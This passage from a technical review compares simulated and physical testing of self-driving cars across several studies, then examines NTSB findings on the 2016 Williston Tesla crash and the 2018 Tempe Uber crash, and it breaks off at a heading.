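Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones, but their tolerance is generous, at roughly two to three times the networks' average error on real images. In every pair outside the tolerance, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images, possibly because it had come to rely too much on the texture of real ones. Some of its failures in the simulator may therefore not occur on a real road.

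For the main comparison, the researchers generated 90 new drives that also included rain, snow and fog. A network failed the online test if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane. To find a comparable offline threshold, they calculated which steering error would take a car a metre off course at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and 22.5 × sin 2.5° is about 1 metre, so they counted a network as failing offline if its average error reached 2.5 degrees.

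| Network | Passed both | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Failed both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 54% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 37% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 40% |

The networks failed online in 224 of the 270 drives, and the offline test missed 150 of these failures, or two-thirds. In one drive, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre, much as network B's car did.

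Part of the disagreement comes from how the team scored the tests. The offline score is an average over the whole drive, while the online score is the car's greatest distance from the centre. A network that steers well except on one bend can pass the offline test and fail the online one, even if its errors don't build up over time.

Of the 76 cases where the offline error was large enough to count as a failure, 74 were also online failures. (According to the paper's abstract, this "always" happened, but there were two exceptions, both just over the offline threshold and on short roads.) A large offline error raised the chance of an online failure only to 97 per cent, from 83 per cent across all drives.

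A simulated drive could take 20 to 30 minutes, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which testing on single images would be enough. They used a rule-learning program to generate candidate rules for when the two tests would agree or disagree, then ran more drives until they knew each rule's accuracy to within ten percentage points. The study took more than 700 drives and about 350 hours of simulation.

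Rules for predicting when the two kinds of test would agree were right at most 71 per cent of the time. The best rule, for Chauffeur on one kind of straight road, had seemed 90 per cent accurate before the extra drives. Disagreement was sometimes easier to predict. The tests disagreed about Autumn 95 per cent of the time on curved roads, so a tester with limited time could focus on those. Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be sufficient for a system that only warns the driver, because its outputs don't move the car.

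### The same pedestrian in two simulators

All of these online failures occurred in PreScan, and another simulator might have produced different ones. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a system called PeVi in both PreScan and a rival simulator, Pro-SiVIC. PeVi uses a camera to detect pedestrians in front of a car and warn the driver. It doesn't steer, so accumulated steering errors can't explain any difference between the two simulators' results.

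Borg and colleagues kept the scene simple, with a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two-dimensional starting position, looking for cases in which the pedestrian came close to the car. The researchers counted a safety violation when PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

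The search found dangerous cases in both simulators, but the cases revealed different weaknesses. The only consistent finding was that PeVi was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h. When the team replayed cases from one simulator in the other, the violations differed notably, and even the car and the pedestrian moved differently.

The same test can also give different results when repeated in the same simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports that 1 to 5 per cent of tests in its 2022 experiments had unstable outcomes, depending on the definition of failure, and the researchers excluded those tests from their dataset. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a study by Amini and colleagues, covering several simulators and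 driving systems, which found instability common enough to affect test results significantly. Possible causes include the timing of messages between the driving system and the simulator. In Borg's experiment, PeVi missed about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages, so the team ran each case 20 times and used the most frequent result.

### Failures that recur in every simulator

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco use disagreement between simulators to filter failures. They call a failure simulator-agnostic if the driving system also fails on the same road in another simulator with equivalent capabilities. They assume that a failure recurring in all three of their simulators is a true defect of the driving system.

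Their tool, MultiSim, tries every road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads where the car strays far from the lane centre by similar distances in both. The team then ran a sample of the failing roads five times each in the third simulator and counted the roads on which the car failed every time. They compared MultiSim with a search in a single simulator and with the method of *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which searches separately in two simulators and then combines the results.

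On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's sampled failures recurred, compared with 65 per cent for the earlier method and 47 per cent for the single simulator. The test was easier for MultiSim, because its failures had to recur in only one other simulator, while those from a single simulator had to recur in two. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. A later summary swaps the 65 and 47 per cent, and the abstract gives the gain over a single simulator as 66 per cent, although 70 is only about 49 per cent more than 47.

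These averages combine very different results for the three driving systems. For two of them, nearly all the failures that MultiSim found using the simulators BeamNG and Donkey recurred in a third simulator, Udacity. For the other system, TCP, only about a quarter did, so a tester who saw TCP fail in both BeamNG and Donkey could not have reliably predicted the result in Udacity.

### Fast simulators and detailed ones

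Simulators also differ in how much they leave out. A low-fidelity simulator typically gives the driving system the position of everything around it, instead of making it interpret camera or laser data, and moves the car by a simple formula. A high-fidelity simulator models the sensors and the physics, but runs more slowly. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios at both levels of fidelity, using two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. The two levels gave the same result in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX.

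Nearly all of that agreement was on scenarios that the system passed. The fast and detailed simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios, and the detailed simulators confirmed fewer than one in ten of the failures found in the fast ones. By those figures, always predicting a pass would have matched the detailed simulators more often than the fast simulators did. The paper states that missed failures were more common than false alarms, but its rates imply the opposite.

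SimFusion, the team's tool, learns from such paired runs to predict when the two simulators will agree. If it predicts agreement with enough confidence, it runs the scenario in the fast simulator. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, out of all tests run.

| Driving task | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
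|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 247 of 410 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 177 of 305 |
| Changing lanes on a highway | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 44 of 118 |

The search with the fast simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest confirmed failures. SimFusion found the most confirmed failures and ran 31 per cent fewer detailed simulations than a search that used only the detailed simulator, although many of the failures it found were similar. In the pedestrian task, SimFusion found failures in 94 per cent of the clusters of similar failures, compared with 60 per cent for the detailed simulator alone, but they were less evenly spread across the clusters.

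The saving also means missing some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian task and 16 per cent in the highway task. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when SimFusion has predicted that the detailed simulator would give the same result.

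### What simulators have in common

If a car leaves its lane in two independent simulators, a bug in one of them is unlikely to be the cause, but simulators are rarely independent. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. To match conditions, the ensemble experiments used the same asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather in all three simulators, so a failure that occurs only on wet asphalt can't appear in any of them. If the shared scenery lacks something that the network relies on in real images, the network may also fail in all three for a reason that doesn't exist on a real road.

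A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators, and they suspect that this explains many of the failures specific to Udacity. If a real car also steers poorly, its makers need to know about those failures, but the filter would discard them. *Two is Better Than One* calls it conservative to give priority to failures on which simulators agree. That reduces false alarms, but a cautious safety engineer would also investigate the failures on which the simulators disagree.

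*Two is Better Than One* checked its predictions against a digital twin, a virtual counterpart of a physical car, and found that two simulators together predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone. SimFusion used its detailed simulators as the reference. Both studies therefore judged their results against other simulations, and only tests with a physical car can show how accurate those simulations are.

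## Simulated failures repeated on physical cars

A driving simulator can mislead testers by missing a failure that occurs in reality or by showing one that does not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. To find out how often each happens, researchers have to repeat simulated tests with a physical car, including tests that the car passed in simulation. Some teams do this with a small car.

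### A small car and its simulated twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car that steers itself with a camera and a deep network. They added a copy of their room and track to the Donkey Car's own simulator. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right bends and one left. They matched the simulated camera's lens, height and frame rate to the real camera's, and kept the throttle constant, which gave a top speed of about 5 km/h.

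They tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and a simpler one called Epoch. They trained one copy of each network on 30 laps a person drove in the simulator and another on 30 laps a person drove on the real track. All six copies then drove 50 laps without leaving the road, so the team could attribute later failures to the disturbances they added.

The simulator records how far the car is from the centre of the road, but the physical car records only images, steering angles and throttle. The team therefore had to estimate the physical car's position from its camera images. They first drove the simulated car along five paths, ranging from one edge of the road to the other, and saved 5,362 images, each labelled with the car's position. A network trained on these images would have worked only in the simulator, so they redrew the images to look like the real camera's.

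The team used CycleGAN, a generative model that learns to convert one kind of image into another without matched pairs, to make simulated images look real. They trained it on 5,361 simulated and 6,639 real images of the track. Each redrawn image kept the position label of its simulated original, so the team could train a second network to predict the position from the redrawn images. They could then apply this network to images from the physical car.

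To check the estimates, they placed the physical car by hand along the same five paths and labelled 6,638 images. The average error was 2.3 centimetres, or about 4 per cent of the road's width, which is accurate enough to tell whether the car is near the edge. The car was not driving when it took these pictures, so the check doesn't cover blur from its own motion.

On ordinary laps, steering angles did not differ significantly between simulator and track. The car's position on the road did differ significantly for all three networks, though the difference was negligible in size for Epoch. The physical car took a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often, possibly because its images were noisier and its wheels responded with a delay. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have overstated how closely the simulator matched the track.

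### Corrupted images on the track

While the car was driving, the team then altered every camera image before the network received it. They used 19 corruptions from the family used to build ImageNet-C, each at five levels of severity. In a snow test, for example, the physical car drove on a dry indoor track while its network received camera images with artificial snow added. The physical runs therefore tested the effects of a real camera, motor and road surface, but not of real weather.

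They also tried an adversarial attack, which adds one fixed pattern to every image to push the steering left or right. Testing the corruptions and the attack took 642 one-lap runs, half in the simulator and half on the track.

Each run received a severity score. A lap without leaving the road scored 0. If the car left the road but recovered, the run scored 2 to 6, and if it left for good, the run scored 11 to 15. Within each range, failures earlier on the track scored higher.

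The simulated and physical cars had the same score in 165 of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and level (58 per cent). The physical car did worse in 76 (27 per cent) and the simulated car in 44 (15 per cent).

Requiring the same score is strict, because the simulated and physical cars must fail in the same way and in the same fifth of the track. They agreed more often on whether the car stayed on the road. The paper's counts imply that both cars stayed on the road in 61 settings and both left it in 181, which together make up about 85 per cent of the settings. These figures are approximate, because one table lists 86 clean laps in simulation and another lists 88. But the physical car failed in 72 per cent of all settings, so always predicting failure would have been right that often without a simulator.

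By these counts, the physical car failed about nine times in ten when the simulated car failed, so false alarms were fairly rare. But it also failed roughly 29 per cent of the time when the simulated car passed.

The direction of the error depended on the kind of corruption. The table shows the total number of laps, across the three networks, in which the car never left the road.

| Kind of corruption | Settings | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the physical track |
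|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Compression, pixelation and stretching | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The simulator produced too few failures under blur and changes of light, and slightly too many under the other conditions. A tester therefore could not correct for the gap by adding a fixed percentage to the simulated failures. Because the errors partly cancelled, the total number of failures rose only from 197 in simulation to 206 on the track, but failures from which the car did not recover rose from 152 to 191.

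Some of the disagreement could be due to chance. The 642 runs allow only one lap per setting in each environment, and a physical car may behave differently when the same setting is repeated. Repeating a few settings ten times on the track would have shown how often the physical car's result changes from lap to lap.

Under the adversarial attack, by contrast, the physical car never did worse than the simulated one. The two had the same score in 20 of 36 settings, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. Chauffeur stayed on the road in all 12 of its physical laps under attack, but in only 4 of 12 simulated ones. The team suggests that the noise and variety of real images make the added pattern less effective. They conclude that testers can reliably run such attacks in simulation alone.

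That conclusion needs more evidence than one attack on three networks. DAVE-2 received the worst possible score in every run under attack in both environments, so a third of the comparisons could not have come out worse on the physical car. The team also added the pattern to the image after the camera took it, so the runs did not test an attack placed in the scene itself, such as on a roadside sign.

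### Choosing which tests to repeat

Physical tests take time, so when the car passed a test in simulation, the team used the network's uncertainty to decide whether to repeat it on the track. They measured uncertainty by processing each image many times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. If the steering angles vary widely, the network is uncertain about that image. Their rule was to repeat a test on the track only if the average uncertainty during the simulated lap was above the median.

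They applied the rule to 86 settings in which the simulated car had passed. The physical car failed in 25 of these, and in 21 of the 25 it left the road and did not return. The rule selected 42 of the 86 settings for physical testing and skipped the other 44.

Uncertainty clearly helped predict failures. Half of the 42 selected settings failed on the track, compared with 4 of the 44 skipped ones. But all four missed failures were severe, out of 21 severe failures in total, so the rule missed 19 per cent of them. The paper reports 5 per cent because it divides the four by all 86 settings, most of which did not fail. It also reports saving about 13 hours, although skipping 44 tests at the stated five minutes each would save less than four.

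The team set the threshold and tested the rule on the same runs, so the rule would need a trial on another track before anyone relied on it. Sixteen of the 25 failures came from DAVE-2 and only one from Epoch, so the result also depends heavily on a single network.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated and physical cars ran different trained networks. The networks in each pair had the same design, but one had learned from simulated images and the other from real ones. A difference in their driving could therefore come from the training data as well as from the simulator. A carmaker usually wants to know whether a particular trained network's failures in the simulator will recur on the road, and the experiment provides only indirect evidence about that.

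The team used one short track and one small car, with no traffic or pedestrians and no need to brake. They acknowledge that the results may not hold in other physical settings. A full-size car has different tyres, brakes and sensors, and the deep network is usually only one of several programs it runs.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects obstacles by applying deep networks to data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The researchers built a simulated copy of part of the site from lidar scans and photographs.

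They chose one situation. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then continues. Three numbers define each test: how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far he walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long he hesitates (1 to 3 seconds). A program picked values at random within these ranges, ran each test in the simulator and computed

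$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 2.5$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian at time $t$. A test counts as unsafe if $\rho$ is negative. Because the distance is from the car's centre, a pedestrian in front of the bumper at 2.5 metres is only 40 centimetres away, while one beside the door is about a metre and a half away. Some unsafe runs were therefore not near-collisions.

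About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers selected seven tests to repeat on the track: two unsafe ones (F1 and F2), three safe ones with unsafe neighbours (M1 to M3), and two safe ones with only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). There, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so a person started it when a countdown ended.

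| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Tests that were unsafe in simulation produced unsafe behaviour in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5 per cent), including a collision with the dummy. Tests that were safe in simulation stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3 per cent). The paper's introduction describes these as percentages of test cases, but they are percentages of runs. Both test cases that were unsafe in simulation produced at least one unsafe run on the track, as did one of the five that were safe in simulation.

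This is better evidence for simulation than a list of confirmed failures, because the researchers also ran tests they expected the car to pass. If the car had failed those just as often, the simulator's results would have been useless for predicting failures on the track. But all 23 runs were variations on a single encounter. The sample also leaves out a group of unsafe tests with long delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce. And five hand-picked safe tests are a poor basis for estimating how many of the other simulated passes would have failed on the track.

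The same test gave very different results from run to run. In M2, the closest distance varied from about 3 to 14 metres. In M3, the car came within 2 metres of the dummy in one run and stayed about 6 metres away in the other two. Part of this variation comes from the countdown and from small errors in the car's starting position. A single physical run would have been a poor check on the simulator, which is a reason for caution about the single laps in *Mind the Gap!*.

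To separate imprecise timing from faults in the simulator, the researchers extracted the actual timings from recordings of four track runs and simulated each run five more times with those timings. They compared the paths using dynamic time warping, which lines up two recordings in time and averages the distance between them. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by about 0.9 to 1.4 on this measure, and from one another by about 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

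Fremont's team concluded that the simulator was good enough to find useful track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave. The simulator itself gives the same result every time, so the differences among the five repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or from the timing of its connection to the simulator.

The researchers also used the recordings to suggest a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it detected him but wrongly predicted that he would walk around the car. In the other four, Apollo's planning software switched between letting the pedestrian pass and trying to go first. Testing the detection network on single images could have revealed at most the first of these problems, and in most of the unsafe runs the car had detected the pedestrian.

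Such studies are small because they take a lot of time and labor. Setting up the scenario took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

### Dangerous scenarios without safe ones

In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) also tried simulated scenarios on a physical vehicle. Their tool, ScenGE, uses a language model to invent a road user who behaves dangerously, drawing on traffic rules, driving-test questions and descriptions of common crashes. It then adjusts the paths of nearby vehicles so that they block the tested car's view and leave it less room. In the CARLA simulator, three driving systems that had learned by trial and error collided in an average of 82 per cent of ScenGE's scenarios, compared with 75 per cent of those from the best earlier generator.

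The researchers arranged two similar situations on a closed road and ran each 15 times. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from a hidden position, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 runs. In the other, the vehicle turned left across the path of an accelerating scooter and failed to change its course in 9 runs. The team had limited the vehicle's speed for safety, so the same situations might be harder to handle in ordinary traffic.

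The trial shows that one vehicle handled two difficult situations badly. Liu and colleagues call this "definitive, physical-world evidence" that their scenarios identify physical risks, but they report no physical run of a scenario that the simulator had predicted to be safe. Without such runs, we can't tell whether ScenGE had found an unusual weakness or the vehicle reacted late to pedestrians in general.

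The trial also used different driving systems in the two environments. The 82 per cent comes from three systems that existed only in simulation, while the physical vehicle was a commercial one. The outcomes differ as well, since the simulated figure counts collisions and the physical one counts late or missing reactions. The similar percentages are therefore no evidence that the simulator was accurate.

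In a separate survey, 30 licensed drivers watched videos of 40 scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.8 out of 5 on average. This suggests that such scenarios could happen on a road, but does not measure how often they do.

### What researchers measure and practitioners trust

Few studies of the simulation-to-reality gap compare whether the car passed or failed, the outcome that matters most to a tester. Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies published since 2018 that measure the gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. They define the gap broadly, to include both a camera image that looks too clean and a car that brakes too late.

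About three-quarters of the studies propose a way to reduce the gap. Most often, in 107 studies, they measure sensors and perception, such as whether an object detector works equally well on simulated and real images. Another 96 measure the car's behaviour or path. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and just 8 report a pass/fail or disengagement rate (how often a person has to take over). Even these studies may not have compared those outcomes with a physical car's.

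The comparisons with reality also vary in strength. In 55 studies, every part of the reference was real, from the road scene to the sensors and controls, and 50 of these included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. Many others used recorded data, which is a fair reference for how a camera image looks but not for how a car drives.

More realistic images do not necessarily make a test's results more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that studies rarely link the two, and they recommend that researchers test the particular claim they want to make. A team that improves simulated rain, for example, would have to show that cars now pass and fail the same rainy tests in simulation and on a track. Their literature review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English and excludes industrial reports, so it may miss much of the track testing that companies do.

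*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Eight described moving between levels of testing, from computer models to the real software, then the real hardware, and finally the whole vehicle. They use simulation for large numbers of tests and for situations too rare or dangerous to stage, and physical tests when the result depends on sensors, delays or hardware faults.

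These practitioners judge a simulator by its purpose. A simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route around an obstacle but not for testing whether the car sees the obstacle, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. This fits the small car's results, where simulation was most misleading about light and blur.

One engineer said that developers often compress a network so that it runs fast enough on a car's computer, and that the compressed version may behave differently from the one they tested. Better simulated scenery would not solve this problem, so his company tested the network again in simulation after converting it. Another practitioner reported occasional critical failures that nobody could reproduce under the same conditions. Similarly, Fremont's car came close to the dummy in only one run of M3.

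One practitioner also warned that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI tools can become unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. The companies keep adding situations from road data to their collections, but none of the interviewees had a reliable way to tell when their collection was complete enough.

Song and colleagues interviewed only nine people, seven of whom they already knew or had reached through earlier work with industry, and they did not inspect the companies' tests. Still, no participant described simulation as sufficient on its own. To decide on a release, participants combined test results with requirements, engineering judgement and distance driven on public roads. One company released its system in stages, with a mileage target for each, but an analyst at another found it hard to determine how much road data would show that a system was mature.

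## Three road crashes and what investigators found

By March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one 11-mile loop through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. On March 18, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Papers that present tools for testing deep networks often cite crashes like this one to show why developers need such tools.

Mzoughi and colleagues discuss two crashes. They attribute a fatal accident involving an autopilot system to "failure in handling lighting conditions different from its training data", citing a BBC News story with a headline about criminal charges against the operator of Uber's car. They also write that in a Tesla crash "a white truck was missed due to the brightness of the sky", citing a Guardian article from June 2016. If lighting caused these crashes, a tool that brightens and darkens images would be a natural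 way to look for the weakness beforehand.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had published full reports on both crashes years before 2025. It names a probable cause and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. The NTSB did not mention lighting in either probable cause.

### A trailer across the highway near Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a Florida highway at 74 mph (119 km/h). A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of automatic steering within the lane and cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is supposed to watch the road throughout.

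The evidence neither confirms nor excludes the explanation that Mzoughi and colleagues repeat. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car. A witness driving behind the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. Glare in the car's camera is therefore unlikely, but a pale trailer could still have been hard to pick out against a pale sky. Nobody can check what the camera recorded, because the images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

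But a darker sky would probably not have saved the driver. Tesla had designed the car's collision warning and automatic braking to respond to slow, stopped or slowing vehicles ahead in the same lane. The car could also brake for an object it couldn't classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. The car's records contain no evidence that it detected the truck.

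The whole industry shared this limitation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their automatic brakes. None had designed the brakes in cars up to the 2016 model year to respond to crossing traffic. NHTSA also tested a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it.

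A test generator that alters images might have shown that the camera's software recognised a trailer less reliably as the sky behind it grew brighter. It would have been much less likely to reveal that the car did not brake for crossing trucks in any light. Tools such as DeepTest look for changes in output, so a system that does not brake for a crossing truck under either a dark or a bright sky passes because its output is the same. NHTSA's testers found the problem on a track because they knew that the car should brake.

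Pei and colleagues asserted that Tesla had no such case in its test set. If so, the set lacked a type of crash that regulators already knew about. In a research project that began in 2007, NHTSA had listed eight types of collision between vehicles for which it wanted tests of automatic braking. Two of them closely resembled the Williston crash, but the project could not demonstrate and validate a test for either.

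Both drivers also had time to prevent the collision. From the crest of the hill before the junction, they could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The truck driver failed to give way, and the Tesla driver did not brake or steer away. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and in those 37 minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

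Autopilot measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph, a driver could let go for between one and five minutes, depending on conditions, before the first visual warning. This driver received seven visual warnings on the trip, six of which were followed by a chime, and each time he responded enough to keep the system running. The NTSB considered force on the wheel a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It could not determine why this driver was inattentive.

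He was also using Autopilot on a highway with junctions and private driveways. Tesla's manual restricted the automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses, but the software let him switch Autopilot on anyway.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer warned against. Testing a network on altered images would not expose either design problem. To find them, Tesla would have had to observe ordinary drivers on long trips and check where its software let them use the system.

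NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the brakes and Autopilot had performed as designed. The crash could still count as a failure under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, which covers inadequate specifications. Tesla had updated the software in September 2016. At high speed, the first warning now came after two or three minutes, and a driver who got three alerts lost automatic steering for an hour or until he restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

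The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. On 1 March 2019, another driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his car, with Autopilot engaged, struck a semitrailer (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

### Six seconds in Tempe

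Uber's test car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which used lidar, radar and cameras. One employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) towards the woman, who was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next from the car's data.

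| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 45 | unknown object (from lidar, as are all later entries) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
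| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a goal that depended on its classification. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

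Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. Several seconds of measurements showed steady movement across the road, but the system kept starting again from a single position. Each time, it treated the object as stationary or moving with the traffic, and for most of the six seconds both assumptions placed her outside the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to pass to the right of a stationary object. She was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

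Discarding old positions was a design decision, and so was the treatment of unknown objects. The system also assigned no goal to a person outside a crosswalk, although it could predict her path from her speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

The classification may well have come from a learned component, but the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the most detailed description of the driving system, does not explain how the classification worked. It also does not mention training data, so it does not support the claim that the lighting differed from what the system had learned. It was night, but the street lights were on and Uber allowed testing in the dark. Radar and lidar don't depend on daylight because they send out their own signals.

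Darkness may still have played a part. The woman becomes visible in the car's forward-camera recording only about two seconds before impact. Better light might have given the system useful images sooner, which might have steadied the classification. However, the NTSB's timeline attributes none of the classifications to a camera.

A generator that alters camera images would therefore have tested the wrong sensor. A similar tool for lidar data might have shown that the system classified a person pushing a bicycle inconsistently. But a test that scores one input at a time would count "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" as three wrong answers. It could not show that switching between them erased the record of the pedestrian's movement, because that happens only over a sequence of inputs.

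A simulation of the whole system could have revealed the problem if it had included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Borg and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a simple simulated scene. For Uber, running such a test would have been easier than recognising that its tests should include people its design had left out.

### Limits on braking

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when this second began.

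Uber had also limited the system's braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. After the one-second wait, the car would brake if it could still prevent a collision within these limits. Otherwise, the system would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

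The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what these rules cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had started to brake at once but stayed within Uber's limits, it would probably have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car's brakes could achieve an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, the stopping distance is

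$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21 \text{ metres}$$

This assumes full braking from the first instant, which no real car achieves. Even with realistic braking, the car might have hit her at a much lower speed, or she might have walked clear. So the car responded late partly because of numbers that engineers had written into a specification. A track test with a dummy would cover those numbers, but a classifier test would not.

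The Volvo also had factory-fitted warning and automatic braking systems that could detect pedestrians. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

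Those results may be optimistic, because the simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the braking system's stated limit for pedestrians, when the automatic braking would have started. The NTSB nevertheless found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. The gap came from combining two companies' products, so neither would have found it by testing its own network alone.

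### The operator and the company

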